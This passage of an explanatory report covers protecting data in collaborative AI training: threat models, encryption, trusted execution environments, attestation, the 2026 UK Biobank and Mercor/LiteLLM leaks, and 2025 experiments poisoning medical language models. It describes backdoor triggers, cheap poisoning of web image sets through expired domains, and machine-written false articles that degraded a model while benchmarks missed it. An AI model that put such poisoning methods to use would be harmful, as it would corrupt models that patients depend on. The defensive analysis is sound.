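# Protecting sensitive AI training data when many organisations contribute it

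## How several organisations train one model, and what can happen to their data

In collaborative training, several organisations train one machine-learning model on their own data. They do this when each has too few records to train a good model alone, and when law, contract or commercial interest prevents them from sharing those records with each other. Common examples are a diagnostic model trained on patient records from many hospitals and a fraud detector trained on payment records from many banks.

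Suppose five hospitals want to train one model to find early lung cancer in chest scans. Each has ten thousand scans, along with the radiologists' findings. The model is a program whose answers depend on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training runs scans through the program, compares its answers with the radiologists' findings and adjusts the weights slightly each time to bring later answers closer. A model trained on one hospital's patients and one maker's scanners may do badly elsewhere, so there is a medical reason to use all fifty thousand scans. But each patient gave a scan to only one hospital, not to the other four, let alone to the companies the hospitals will hire to do the work.

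### Who takes part

Each hospital is a *contributor*, an organisation that supplies data for the joint model. The *model owner*, here a software company, writes the training code and keeps the finished weights, which are its product. A *service operator* runs the system that starts the training, connects the hospitals and combines their results. The *cloud provider* owns the machines that all this runs on. One company often holds two of these roles; for example, a model owner may well also be the service operator.

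Their interests differ even if nobody is dishonest. A hospital might want to know how many cancers a neighbouring hospital missed. It also controls the data it contributes, so it could label scans carelessly, and an intruder on its network could do more damage. The model owner might want to keep copies of the scans for its next product, and because its code processes every record, a few extra lines could send them out. The operator's administrators can swap one version of the software for another. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024) describes Citadel++, a research system whose developers addressed this risk by publishing their service code for both data owners and model owners to inspect. The cloud provider probably has no interest in the scans, but its administrators control the machines, and so does anyone who bribes, hacks or legally compels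 them.

Researchers make different assumptions about who can be trusted. *DataGuard* (2026), a design for training hardware, assumes that the central party, which combines the results, may be malicious, but that every hospital or bank can trust its own machines. Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues, in *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning*, argue that the contributors and the central party must trust each other. Contributors rely on the central party to send safe code, admit only trustworthy participants and use the model only as agreed, while the central party relies on them to supply good data and follow the protocol. The second view fits the five hospitals better, since a model corrupted by one of them could harm patients at all five.

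It helps that the hospitals know each other by name and can sign contracts, unlike the owners of a million phones. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, concludes that such institutions can therefore justify heavier defences, including special hardware and contractual audit logs.

### What can go wrong, and when

*Unauthorised access* means reading records without the contributor's permission. *Manipulation* means changing data after the contributor has approved it, whether in storage, in transit over a network or during a computation. *Poisoning* means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves wrongly. An intruder who relabels stored scans is doing both manipulation and poisoning, but the two need different defences. Software can detect a change made after approval by comparing the data the hospital approved with the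 data the program used, but this comparison cannot reveal scans that were already false when the hospital submitted them.

Poisoned data can make a model less accurate. It can also plant a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, the lung model might call any scan healthy if it has a small mark in one corner. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns that poisoning can be hard to detect in large and complex datasets, especially when the data was compromised at the source.

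Poisoned data can also come from outside the contributing organisations. Suppose the hospitals start from a general image model that somebody else trained on pictures from the web. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes how those pictures could be poisoned. Web image collections are often lists of addresses, some of them on expired domains. Anyone who buys those domains can choose the pictures that later users download from them. The agencies say that enough control for effective poisoning costs roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 in some.

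Each threat can arise at several steps of the hospitals' project:

| Step | Unauthorised access | Manipulation | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital collects and labels scans | Staff or intruders copy files | An intruder edits approved files | Someone at the hospital adds false scans or labels |
| Data travel to another site | An eavesdropper copies them | An attacker alters them on the way | An impostor sends false data under a hospital's name |
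| Data wait in storage | Administrators or intruders copy them | The same people overwrite them | An altered file carries the poison into training |
| The program trains | Whoever controls the machine reads its memory | The same person changes data, code or weights | A contributor returns false results from its share of the work |
| People use the model | Users draw training records out of it with crafted queries | An attacker replaces the weights | The trigger sets off a backdoor |

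The last row is easy to overlook. A finished model retains traces of its training data, so locking up the scans after training does not remove the risk. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists attacks that exploit these traces without touching the original files. Some establish whether a particular record was in the training set, and others recover pieces of the records.

### Where ordinary protection stops

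Security engineers distinguish three states of data. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) calls data "at rest" when it is in storage, "in transit" when it is crossing a network and "in use" when it is being processed. Encryption, which makes data unreadable without a key, protects the first two well. The NSA and its partners name AES-256 as the standard cipher and TLS, which also secures web pages, as the protocol for data in transit. They recommend protecting data during processing too, but the encryption standards they name cover storage and transport.

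Data in use is harder to protect because an ordinary program cannot train on encrypted scans. It fetches the key, decrypts the scans into memory and works on them in plain form throughout training. In a cloud, the program usually runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, states that the cloud provider can read the memory of those virtual machines without restriction. Encryption therefore protects the hospitals' scans from thieves and eavesdroppers, but not from whoever runs the computer that holds the key.

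Conventional data security depends on that person being a trusted custodian. The Confidential Computing Consortium observes that classic threat models treat a system's owner or operator as trusted. *AI Data Security* likewise addresses its measures to "system owners". This assumption does little harm when a hospital trains its own model on its own servers. But when five hospitals, a software company and a cloud provider work together, there is no custodian they all trust, and the other conventional measures have the same problem.

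Access control is a list of who may open which files, and the operating system enforces it. It keeps hospital employees without permission from opening the scans, but it does not constrain the operating system's administrators, who can change the list. The NSA and its partners add that, in general, the output of an AI system should carry the same classification as its input. For the five hospitals, that would mean restricting the finished model as tightly as the scans, but the project is meant to give the model to all five and perhaps to sell it.

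Hashing makes changes to data detectable. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. If a hospital publishes the hash of its dataset, others can later check that training used the same files, and a digital signature ties the hash to the hospital. The agencies also recommend a signed, append-only ledger of every change, so that no single party can alter data unnoticed. Of the conventional measures, this one comes closest to meeting the needs of organisations that distrust each other. However, it doesn't stop anyone from reading the data, and somebody still has to run the comparison on the training machine and report the result honestly. The Australian Cyber Security Centre adds that such checks only compare data with the source, so they miss any modification made before publication.

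Contracts work by deterrence. The model owner promises to delete the scans after training, and each hospital promises to supply honest data. The NSA and its partners advise data users to consider demanding a formal certificate that a supplier's data is free of "known" compromised material, which would not cover material the supplier has failed to notice. The injured party can bring a claim for a breach only if it finds out about it. Hospitals cannot see into the operator's machines, so they would often have to learn of a breach from the operator.

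De-identified data are records with names and other direct identifiers removed. This limits the harm if files leak, but someone with a second list to match against the records may still be able to identify a person from their age, a rare diagnosis and a date of admission. De-identification therefore depends on recipients not attempting the match. It also does not stop anyone from extracting records from the trained model.

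Differential privacy, which the agencies also recommend, gives a firmer guarantee. It adds random noise to a computation so that including or leaving out any one patient's record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number chosen beforehand. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, and at ε = 1 it is about 2.7. A smaller ε means more noise and usually a less accurate model. If a central party adds the noise, it must first see the exact values, so this approach again requires a custodian. *DataGuard* assumes the central party is malicious, so it relies only on the variant in which each data owner adds noise before sending anything out.

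Measures that keep each organisation's data secret can make poisoning harder to catch. The usual advice is to scan the data for anomalies, filter it, and quarantine outside data on isolated machines until tests are complete, but these steps require someone who is allowed to inspect the data. If five hospitals train a model together, four of them cannot inspect the fifth's scans without the access that the project has to prevent.

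### Pooling the records or moving the model

The simplest way to train jointly is to pool the records. Each hospital copies its scans to one site, and the training program runs on all fifty thousand. Engineers can then clean the data consistently, remove duplicates and test for poisoned data. But if the pooled collection leaks, it exposes every contributor's patients. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that such collections are attractive targets. AI developers often create them anyway because training runs more efficiently when the data is in one place.

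Federated learning trains a shared model without any scan leaving its hospital. A central server sends the same initial model to the five hospitals. Each hospital trains it on its own scans and returns a *model update*, which is either its new weights or the gradients, numbers that give the direction and size of the shift each weight needs. The server combines the updates, commonly by a weighted average. If hospital k holds n_k of the n scans and returns weights w_k, the new model is the sum of (n_k/n) × w_k over all hospitals, so five hospitals with equal numbers of scans each count for a fifth. The server sends the new model back to the hospitals, and the process repeats until the model meets the agreed stopping rule. Updates can still leak information about the scans, and the server never sees the data it would need to check an update.

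Cryptographic methods go further by allowing computation on data without any single machine having access to it in readable form. In secure multi-party computation, several parties jointly calculate a result without revealing their inputs to each other. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic directly on encrypted data. The difficulty is the amount of computation these methods require. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) report in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that PUMA, a leading multi-party system for language models, takes about five minutes to produce a single token, a fragment of a word, from a model with seven billion weights. Training a model takes vastly more computation than using one. These computing demands are a large part of why attention has turned to hardware-based protection.

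### Trusted execution environments

Software on an ordinary server runs in layers. The hypervisor, at the bottom, divides the machine into virtual machines. Operating systems run above it, and applications run above those. Each layer can inspect and change the ones above it. An administrator can use this access to repair a broken machine, but also to copy scans. A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, is a part of a processor that isolates code and data in use from the rest of the machine, including its operator. The processor blocks access from the lower layers, so the hypervisor can still start or stop a program in the TEE but cannot look inside it.

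Isolation within the processor does little to protect data that is readable in the memory chips outside it, so the processor also encrypts the data in memory. ANSSI describes this in three steps. The processor reads encrypted data from memory and decrypts it with a key specific to the workload. The program works on the decrypted data inside the TEE. When the results leave the TEE, the processor encrypts them before writing them to memory. The key stays in the hardware, where even the most privileged software cannot read it.

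TEEs come in two main forms. Intel's SGX protects a single process, which keeps the trusted code small but often forces programmers to restructure their applications. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, called a *confidential virtual machine*. Existing software runs there unchanged, but the protected area then includes an entire operating system and any faults it has. Training projects tend to use confidential virtual machines because they are more convenient. Nvidia has extended similar protection to the graphics processors that do most of the arithmetic in training.

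The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines a TEE as an environment that assures three properties: outsiders cannot view the data in use, alter the data, or alter the code. The first is *confidentiality* and the other two are *integrity*. They are easy to confuse because the same device supplies both, but either can fail alone. An administrator who cannot read the scans might still corrupt the training by replacing an encrypted block of memory with an older one. A public ledger has excellent integrity but no confidentiality. Homomorphic encryption hides the data but does not by itself prove that the server performed the right calculation on it.

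How much protection a TEE offers depends on the attacker. ANSSI points out that the hardware makers explicitly exclude physical attacks from what they promise to withstand. A vendor's description of hardware enclaves (another name for TEEs) as tamper-proof against physical access, repeated in RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, is therefore wrong as a general statement. TEEs can also leak information through side channels, such as a computation's timing or its pattern of memory use. ANSSI concludes that the technology makes attacks harder and is worth switching on, but that it is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted, active attack. Users who fear such an attack should choose a provider they trust or use their own machines. For the hospitals, a TEE protects well against casual snooping and many intruders, but less well against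 a cloud provider determined to get in.

### What attestation proves

A remote hospital cannot see whether the data centre is using a TEE or what software runs in it. In *remote attestation*, the hardware signs a report that the hospital can use to check that the TEE is genuine and identify the software running in it. The report contains a *measurement*, a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into the TEE. If the five hospitals have agreed on a training program, each can compute the expected hash and keep it as a reference value.

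The hospital first opens a secure connection and sends a challenge, in effect an unpredictable random number. The hardware gathers its evidence, which includes the measurement, the processor model and the firmware version, and signs it together with the challenge. *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues) explains that the signing key is unique to the processor and stored in its hardware fuses, and that the manufacturer vouches for the key with a certificate. The hospital checks the signature and the certificate, compares the measurement with its reference value, and confirms that the report contains its own challenge, which stops an attacker from replaying an old report. The hospital sends its scans, or the key that unlocks them, only after these checks pass.

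Both halves of the report matter because the hypervisor could read the scans if the agreed program ran outside a TEE, and a different program inside a genuine TEE could send them to anyone. A valid report rules out both, as long as the manufacturer is honest and its keys have not leaked. A hospital can use it to confirm, for example, that it is dealing with a program that outputs only the trained model.

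The hash identifies the program but doesn't show whether it can be trusted. In principle a hospital could download all the source code, review it, compile it and compare hashes. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues think this is unrealistic for cloud services, because serious flaws go unnoticed for years even in code that experts have examined, and because the software often changes weekly. They propose a public ledger of all attested code, so that auditors can later trace misconduct to the person who signed for the code. *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) also argues that attestation alone is not enough, and that open-source firmware and professional audits help but are still insufficient. Review would be somewhat easier for the five hospitals than for users of a chatbot, because the hospitals can freeze one version of the program for a training run, but they would still depend on large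 libraries that none of them wrote.

The measurement may also cover less than a hospital expects. The hardware hashes what the host loads at the start, but the host can add memory pages later that the report does not reflect. To address this, careful designers have each piece of software verify the next before starting it. However, when ANSSI reviewed the market in October 2025, it found no cloud offering for confidential virtual machines that let a customer audit the whole chain, partly because providers insert their own start-up software.

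Attestation is least useful for checking whether the data is true. Allen and colleagues give the example of a weather report. A trusted computer can establish that the report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. Similarly, the hospitals can establish that a set of scans came from the third hospital and that nobody has changed it since, but if that hospital's labels are false, the program will still train on them. A contributor can also commit to its dataset by publishing a hash of it before training begins, which lets software inside the TEE reject any other data. Guo and colleagues recommend this, but say that it does not prevent bad data. It only stops a malicious contributor from adjusting its poisoned data during training.

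## Two leaks in 2026: UK Biobank and Mercor

Two incidents in spring 2026 tested these ordinary protections. UK Biobank, a British charity that holds health data on half a million volunteers, found some of its records for sale on a Chinese marketplace. Mercor, an American company that supplies training data to AI developers, suffered a breach through a free software library. Both organisations had gathered many people's data in one place and let others work with it, as a pooled training project would. However, neither incident was an attack on a joint training run. UK Biobank gives data to researchers who mostly work separately, and Mercor's customers each train their own models.

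### The listings

UK Biobank recruited its volunteers between 2006 and 2010. They answered questions about their health and habits, gave samples, and agreed to let researchers follow them through their medical records. More than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data, according to Rocher and Morley's *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, an editorial otherwise very critical of the charity.

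On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to report that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for private sellers. The Oversight Committee report that UK Biobank (2026) published in June gives the fullest account of what followed. Staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could already download. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants.

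One of these listings described records of all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses. Staff approached the seller as a potential buyer and received screenshots of a small part of the data, which they traced to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The lead researcher there reported that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login to export the data and had posted the listing. Tongji Hospital, the source of another listing, similarly reported that a temporary employee had got in through a registered researcher's account.

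The remaining listing included a screenshot with code numbers in place of participants' names. These matched the code numbers UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The lead researcher in Beijing contacted the seller and reviewed a dataset, but it was one UK Biobank had supplied to a different project, led from a hospital in Shanghai. Nobody has yet explained how the Beijing code numbers got into the listing.

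The committee acknowledges that much of this relies on what the hospitals said, which UK Biobank could not check independently. It believes that nobody bought data from the listings. That is only partly reassuring, because an investigator working for UK Biobank obtained an extract of real participant data connected with one listing, and others could have done the same.

Alibaba took the listings down, and UK Biobank banned the hospitals it held responsible. On 23 April, UK Biobank also shut its analysis platform to all researchers. An independent risk expert appointed by the committee noted that UK Biobank's own monitoring had caught none of the listings. The charity might never have learned of them without the email.

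### How the data got out

When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, the usual way to supply data was to let people download it. Each research institution signed a Material Transfer Agreement, a contract that required the institution to keep the data secure, share it with nobody else and delete it when the project ended, normally after three years. The researchers then worked on their own computers, where UK Biobank could not see what they did.

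Genome sequencing changed the arrangement, mainly because the sequences of half a million people take up petabytes (millions of gigabytes), too much to send to every institution. UK Biobank therefore commissioned the Research Analysis Platform, a cloud service where researchers analyse the data without taking a copy. It opened to all of them in September 2021. The sequences could not leave the platform, but researchers could still download diagnoses, questionnaires and most other data for almost three more years.

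In mid-2024 the charity adopted a "platform-by-default" policy, which required new projects to work on the platform, with few exceptions. By the end of August engineers had marked UK Biobank's data files as non-downloadable in thousands of existing workspaces. The platform still let researchers download files they had made themselves, because they needed to export results such as the summary statistics that journals require.

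The block left a large gap because it applied only to the files UK Biobank had supplied, not to new files that researchers made from their contents. A researcher could put participants' records into a new table, alter it slightly and present it as results, and the platform would not stop the download. Only the contract and a compulsory training course forbade this. The committee believes that the people behind all three listings modified participant-level data and exported them in this way. The evidence is weaker for the Beijing listing because of the unexplained code numbers, and the Xiangya project also held data that it had downloaded in earlier years. UK Biobank is reviewing access logs that go back to mid-2024, but they may be incomplete.

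The platform lacked an *output check*, an inspection of everything that leaves a protected environment, to stop individual records from leaving with it. People who run such environments often call the place where this happens an airlock. UK Biobank knew that it needed one. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England, which runs the health service in England, that family doctors' records would not go onto the platform until output checks were in place. In February 2026 its notice *"Airlock" Output Checking System* (2026) invited bids to build the system. A month later *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, pointed to the apparent lack of output checking.

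UK Biobank delayed because it estimated that checking files by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, and it set out to develop an automated system first. Hiring that many people would be expensive, but it is hard to see why doctors' records needed an output check when hospital diagnoses, already on the platform, did not.

Most of the other conventional measures were in place. UK Biobank followed the Five Safes, a British framework for assessing whether the data, projects, people, settings and outputs are each safe. It removed names and addresses, reviewed every project, ran background checks on researchers and bound their institutions by contract. Users logged in with multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password. The company running the platform watched for unusual downloads, but it raised alerts only after they had happened. To check that outputs were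 safe, UK Biobank reviewed researchers' publications, but this could not catch anyone who did not intend to publish.

The decisive failure was the missing output check. Access control also failed, because other people gained access to registered researchers' accounts, but stricter logins would not have solved the problem. Any registered researcher could have exported the same table under their own name.

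### Copies that nobody can recall

Closing the platform did not affect the data that researchers had already downloaded. Between 2012 and mid-2024, more than 4,000 projects received downloads. In April 2026 about 1,200 of those projects were still running, and the last of them may keep their copies until April 2027. In addition, about 200 institutions have exemptions from the 2024 restrictions, typically until the end of 2026.

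Expired contracts are the larger difficulty. About 700 institutions have failed to confirm that they deleted the data, although the duty to do so outlasts the contract. The committee wants UK Biobank to collect the missing confirmations and audit some of them, which the agreement allows. An audit can find a forgotten copy on a university server, but it can hardly prove that no former student has another on a laptop.

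Some copies have become public by accident. Journals commonly require researchers to publish the code behind their results, and many post it on GitHub, a website for sharing software. If a data file is in the same folder, it can go online with the code. In March 2026 the Guardian reported that this had happened repeatedly. Rocher and Morley cite its findings that UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal takedown notices and that one file held millions of hospital diagnoses and dates for over 400,000 participants.

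The committee's remedy is to remove the data from researchers' own machines so that it cannot leak from them. That should work for future projects, but it comes too late for files that strangers have already copied, as Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at Oxford, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*. A takedown notice removes a file from only one website, so copies elsewhere remain.

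Even with its faults, the platform has a clear advantage over downloads. UK Biobank could close the platform to everyone in a morning, but it has no comparably quick way to cut off access to data on thousands of other people's computers.

### Could anyone identify the participants?

The harm these leaks can do depends largely on whether someone can connect a record to a person. Besides deleting names, UK Biobank withholds exact dates of birth, the hospital that admitted a patient, doctors' free-text notes and rare occupations, and it blurs faces in brain scans. Researchers who ask for a participant's location receive either a one-kilometre grid square or a small census area, but never both, because comparing the two could narrow down an address near a boundary. In thinly populated places, the grid square is ten kilometres wide.

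Genetic data are different because each person's sequence is unique, and blurring cannot change that. The committee considers the practical risk of identification fairly small because an attacker would need a second, named sequence from the same person.

After the Guardian's report in March, Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, assured participants that in 14 years the charity had found no evidence of anyone being "unwillingly identified". The word "unwillingly" refers to an experiment by the newspaper, in which a volunteer gave a reporter their month and year of birth and details of a major operation. The reporter used these to find the volunteer's hospital diagnoses in the leaked data, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*.

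A rough calculation shows why so little information was enough. Participants were between 40 and 69 when they joined, so they were born in roughly 400 different months, with somewhat more than a thousand people in each. Few of those thousand will have had the same major operation, and fewer still at about the same time. More generally, Rocher and Morley note that combinations of common facts often single out one record, even in incomplete datasets.

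The volunteer did cooperate, as UK Biobank points out, but only by giving the reporter two facts that a former spouse, a colleague or an employer might already know. medConfidential's *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026) argues that de-identification stops people from finding a stranger in the data, but that anyone who knows a little about a participant can read the rest of their record. This does not hold for every participant and every fact, but it describes the Guardian's test quite accurately.

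The charity's clean record is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The committee puts known re-identifications at fewer than one in 500,000 over 14 years, but that figure counts only cases that came to UK Biobank's attention, and someone who looks up a neighbour has no reason to report it. The committee accepts that a "motivated actor" could identify a participant by combining the data with public sources, though not easily. It found that research on this risk lacked hard evidence and recommended an outside study that accounts for new AI models.

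The critics seem to have the stronger legal argument. Rocher and Morley cite guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data regulator, under which records count as personal data if someone could re-identify them using public resources and standard investigative techniques. De-identification reduces the harm from a leak, and probably reduced it a good deal in this case, but an organisation still has to keep track of half a million de-identified medical histories.

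### The platform since April

UK Biobank first told researchers to expect the platform back in early May. It then planned a gradual return from September, and Collins (2026) described the stages in *UKB-RAP*. At first, researchers could work on the platform but not download anything. Later in the year, staff would check a limited number of results by hand. An automated system would take over by early 2027, although under the committee's more detailed schedule, developers would finish the part that assesses each file only between April and June of that year.

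UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists the conditions for access. Outside experts must vouch for the platform's security, and the public bodies that supply health records must be satisfied with it. Each institution must also confirm that it has deleted data from finished projects, which gives the 700 that have not confirmed this a strong reason to reply. UK Biobank is also adding controls on downloads and on uploads from untrusted sources.

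The platform had not reopened by the end of September. On 22 October, Collins announced that an independent security company had found that the platform met the requirements, but that the government and the health-data bodies had yet to give approval, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report of 13 November. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a session on 16 December about a "staged reopening" and what they will be able to export from the platform. UK Biobank has promised not to give researchers any newly linked health records, including those from family doctors, until the output checks are in place.

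The long closure has harmed people who did nothing wrong. Louise Thomas, who studies medical images at the University of Westminster, told the Science Media Centre in June that doctoral students and other researchers were stuck. She also objected to moving all imaging work onto the platform, because her field trains models that can take months to develop and run even on graphics processors, and she considers that unfeasible there. John Danesh, a Cambridge epidemiologist who sits on UK Biobank's Access Committee, warned that restrictions delay discoveries in ways few people see. Both points are reasonable, and both are also arguments for having built the output check earlier, since everyone was shut out because it was missing.

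### What a TEE would have changed at UK Biobank

UK Biobank's platform is sometimes described as a trusted research environment, which is a controlled workspace for approved people, with rules about what they may bring in and take out. The term is easily confused with "trusted execution environment", which is a protected part of a processor.

An American software company runs UK Biobank's platform on rented cloud servers in Britain. The data left through researchers' accounts, using a download function that the platform offered on purpose. A TEE would not have prevented this, because it would have decrypted the records for those users as designed and then let them export the table. TEEs would have made it much harder for administrators at the software company or the cloud provider to read the records in memory, but nothing in the committee's account suggests that any of them tried.

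Attestation would not have caught the problem either. It could have shown UK Biobank that the genuine platform software was running on genuine hardware, which was presumably the case all along, but the processor cannot distinguish a borrowed login from one used by its owner.

A TEE might have helped if UK Biobank had also changed what the software inside allowed. For example, it could have let researchers only submit a training program, which would run in the TEE and return a finished model, instead of letting them browse the records in a workspace. Attestation would then let the charity verify that only this program had received the data. Rocher recommends a similar approach without the special hardware. He prefers OpenSAFELY, a British platform that sends researchers' code to the data, to the design the committee proposes. The important change in both approaches is to restrict what people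 may see and take away. The TEE adds proof that the machine's operator has not tampered with the software that enforces those restrictions.

An output check is the addition that would have helped UK Biobank most. The committee claims that, with one in place, the incident "should no longer be possible". That is probably right for large tables of records, but it is too optimistic about determined insiders, who could disguise records as something else or photograph a few on the screen. Automated checkers will also have to let through some files that are hard to judge, because refusing them all would make the platform useless.

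A trained model is perhaps the hardest such file to check. It may be the result a researcher legitimately came for, yet the committee sees a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model into reproducing the participants' data it learned from. A checker that looks for rows of records will find none in a list of weights. Inspecting the file is therefore not enough, and output checks for joint training need to either limit what the model can memorise, for example by adding noise during training, or test the finished model for traces of individual people.

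Blocking the platform's outbound internet connections would have done little on its own to prevent the exports, because they went through an approved route. Blocking such connections matters much more when the threat is a program rather than a person.

### Mercor and the LiteLLM library

Mercor recruits specialists, such as doctors and lawyers, to write and grade training material for several competing AI companies. Its systems can therefore hold clues to how each company trains its models, as well as personal information about the specialists.

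The breach began with LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. Such a library is a *dependency*, software that a program needs to run and that somebody else maintains. An automatic tool downloads dependencies from a public registry, often in the newest version, along with any further libraries they need. In March 2026 attackers placed a compromised version of LiteLLM in the registry, where it stayed online for about 40 minutes. It contained code that collected passwords and access keys from the machines that installed it.

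That was long enough because automated systems fetch libraries at all hours. Removing the bad version from the registry did not undo the theft, since a stolen key works until its owner replaces it.

Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM compromise had affected it, along with what it said were thousands of other companies, and that outside specialists were investigating. The extortion group Lapsus$ said it had stolen Mercor's data, and it published samples. Samples can show that thieves have something, but they are poor evidence of how much, and extortionists profit from exaggeration. Mercor initially confirmed how the attackers got in but not what they took. Before that was known, Meta paused its work with Mercor and some of the company's contractors sued, all in the following weeks.

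Most conventional protections offer little against this kind of attack. A library runs as part of the program that loads it, so it can generally read whatever that program can read, including data the program has just decrypted. Access control does not separate the library from the program, and attackers with a valid key look like an authorised user. A hash check against the registry would have passed, because the attackers had put their file there under the library's real name. Contracts bound Mercor and its customers but not the thieves. Mercor failed to control which software could enter its systems.

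A TEE would not have kept the library out. If Mercor had run the same program in one, the processor would have shielded the program's memory from the cloud provider, but the malicious code would still have run inside the TEE, alongside the data. If the organisations sharing a TEE had approved a build that already contained the malicious version of the library, attestation would have confirmed that the approved software was running.

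A fixed build could have led to a better result. In a *fixed build*, the developers record the exact version and hash of every library, and nothing changes until somebody approves an update. A system built this way the day before the attack would have kept using the clean version of LiteLLM. Attestation can enforce this between organisations, because adding the compromised library would change the measurement and contributors would then withhold their keys. This works only if the measurement covers the libraries. A program that fetches them after it starts could bring in malicious code without changing the measurement.

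Fixed builds also delay urgent security repairs. A sensible compromise is to wait a few days before accepting routine updates, while other users and security companies check them for problems. That delay would have been ample against a version that lasted 40 minutes, but it would not help against malicious code that stays hidden for a year.

Another defence would have been to block outbound connections, since malicious code can collect every key on a machine but must send them out before the thieves can use them. A complete block was not practical for a program whose purpose is to contact outside AI services, so Mercor would have needed a short list of permitted addresses. Joint training is easier to confine because the program doesn't need the open internet once the data and code are in place. Designers can go further and run the training code in a sandbox, as Citadel++ does.

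An output check of the kind UK Biobank is building would have been less useful at Mercor. Such a check examines files that people ask to take out, so malicious code could bypass it by sending data out without a request. The check would help only if every route out of the system passed through it.

In both incidents, people read data they should not have. But credentials that let someone read a database often let them change it too, so an intruder at a company that sells training data could alter examples before customers receive them. The sellers on Xianyu raise a similar concern, because they offered records that someone had modified before export, and a buyer who trained a model on them could not tell what had changed.

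## Poisoning a medical language model with a few false documents

Two experiments from 2025 suggest that even a small contributor to a very large project could harm a model with altered records. Researchers used to measure the amount needed as a percentage of the training data, which implied that such a contributor could do little damage. In one experiment, false medical articles making up 0.001% of the training text led a language model to write more harmful medical statements. In the other, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and the amount of clean text around them made almost no difference.

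Both experiments used large language models, which learn to write by predicting the next token in huge quantities of text. Developers usually begin by *pretraining* a model on general text, much of it from the web. They then *fine-tune* it on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. An attacker can poison the data at either stage. A group of hospitals would more likely fine-tune a model that somebody else had pretrained.

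### False medical articles in The Pile

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public text collection that many developers have used for pretraining. They chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that The Pile contains more than 14 million references to these 60 topics, in about 4.5% of its documents.

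Most of the medical terms occur in papers and abstracts from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database, but a significant share come from ordinary web pages that nobody vets. The researchers called a source "vulnerable" if strangers could add text to it with little moderation. They counted Wikipedia as stable because its editors remove most vandalism, but acknowledged that a well-timed false edit could still get into a copy of the site.

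The researchers then had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, write false but plausible medical articles, 5,000 for each topic they attacked. They left other topics alone for comparison. According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, they trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters (weights). They trained one only on clean text. For the other six, they replaced either 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens with false articles. These percentages are shares of all the training text, not of the text on each topic as some press reports say, so these first tests used a very large amount of false text.

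To measure harm, the researchers had each model continue short openings about a disease, drug or procedure, for example about its risks or treatment. People then judged whether hundreds of these passages, from the poisoned and clean models, were harmful. The poisoned models produced more harmful passages, and TechSpot reports that they also did so on medical subjects the attack had not targeted.

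The researchers next looked for the smallest amount of vaccine misinformation that still had an effect. When it made up 0.01% of the training data, over 10% of the answers contained false information, according to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica report. At 0.001%, over 7% still did. These percentages are hard to interpret alone, because a small model trained on clean text also gets medical facts wrong.

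The increase over the clean model is more informative. In *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, Tangermann quotes the researchers as finding 4.8% more harmful content after they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. The corpus size matches the one they used for a larger model with four billion parameters. The 4.8% is presumably in percentage points, since reviewers could not have detected such a small relative change in a few hundred passages.

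The evidence at this lowest dose is fairly weak. Carew, in a summary for physicians, gives a p-value of 0.038, which means that if the false articles had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about one in 26 experiments. Carew also notes that the researchers used only one dataset. However, the higher error rate at ten times the dose makes a real effect more likely.

Alber and colleagues also tried to repair the poisoned models. They told one to follow evidence-based medicine and gave it relevant abstracts from a collection of 23 million. They fine-tuned another on about 16,000 medical questions and answers. None of this significantly reduced the harm. But the researchers had not taught the models to follow instructions or use supplied text, as developers do with commercial chatbots. A partial repair would also have been hard to detect because the poisoning had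 increased the harm so little.

### Why the benchmarks missed it

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Alber and colleagues used five medical benchmarks with about 6,500 questions in total, many of them from medical exams. The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean one, so a hospital that chose its model by these scores would have had no warning of the poisoning.

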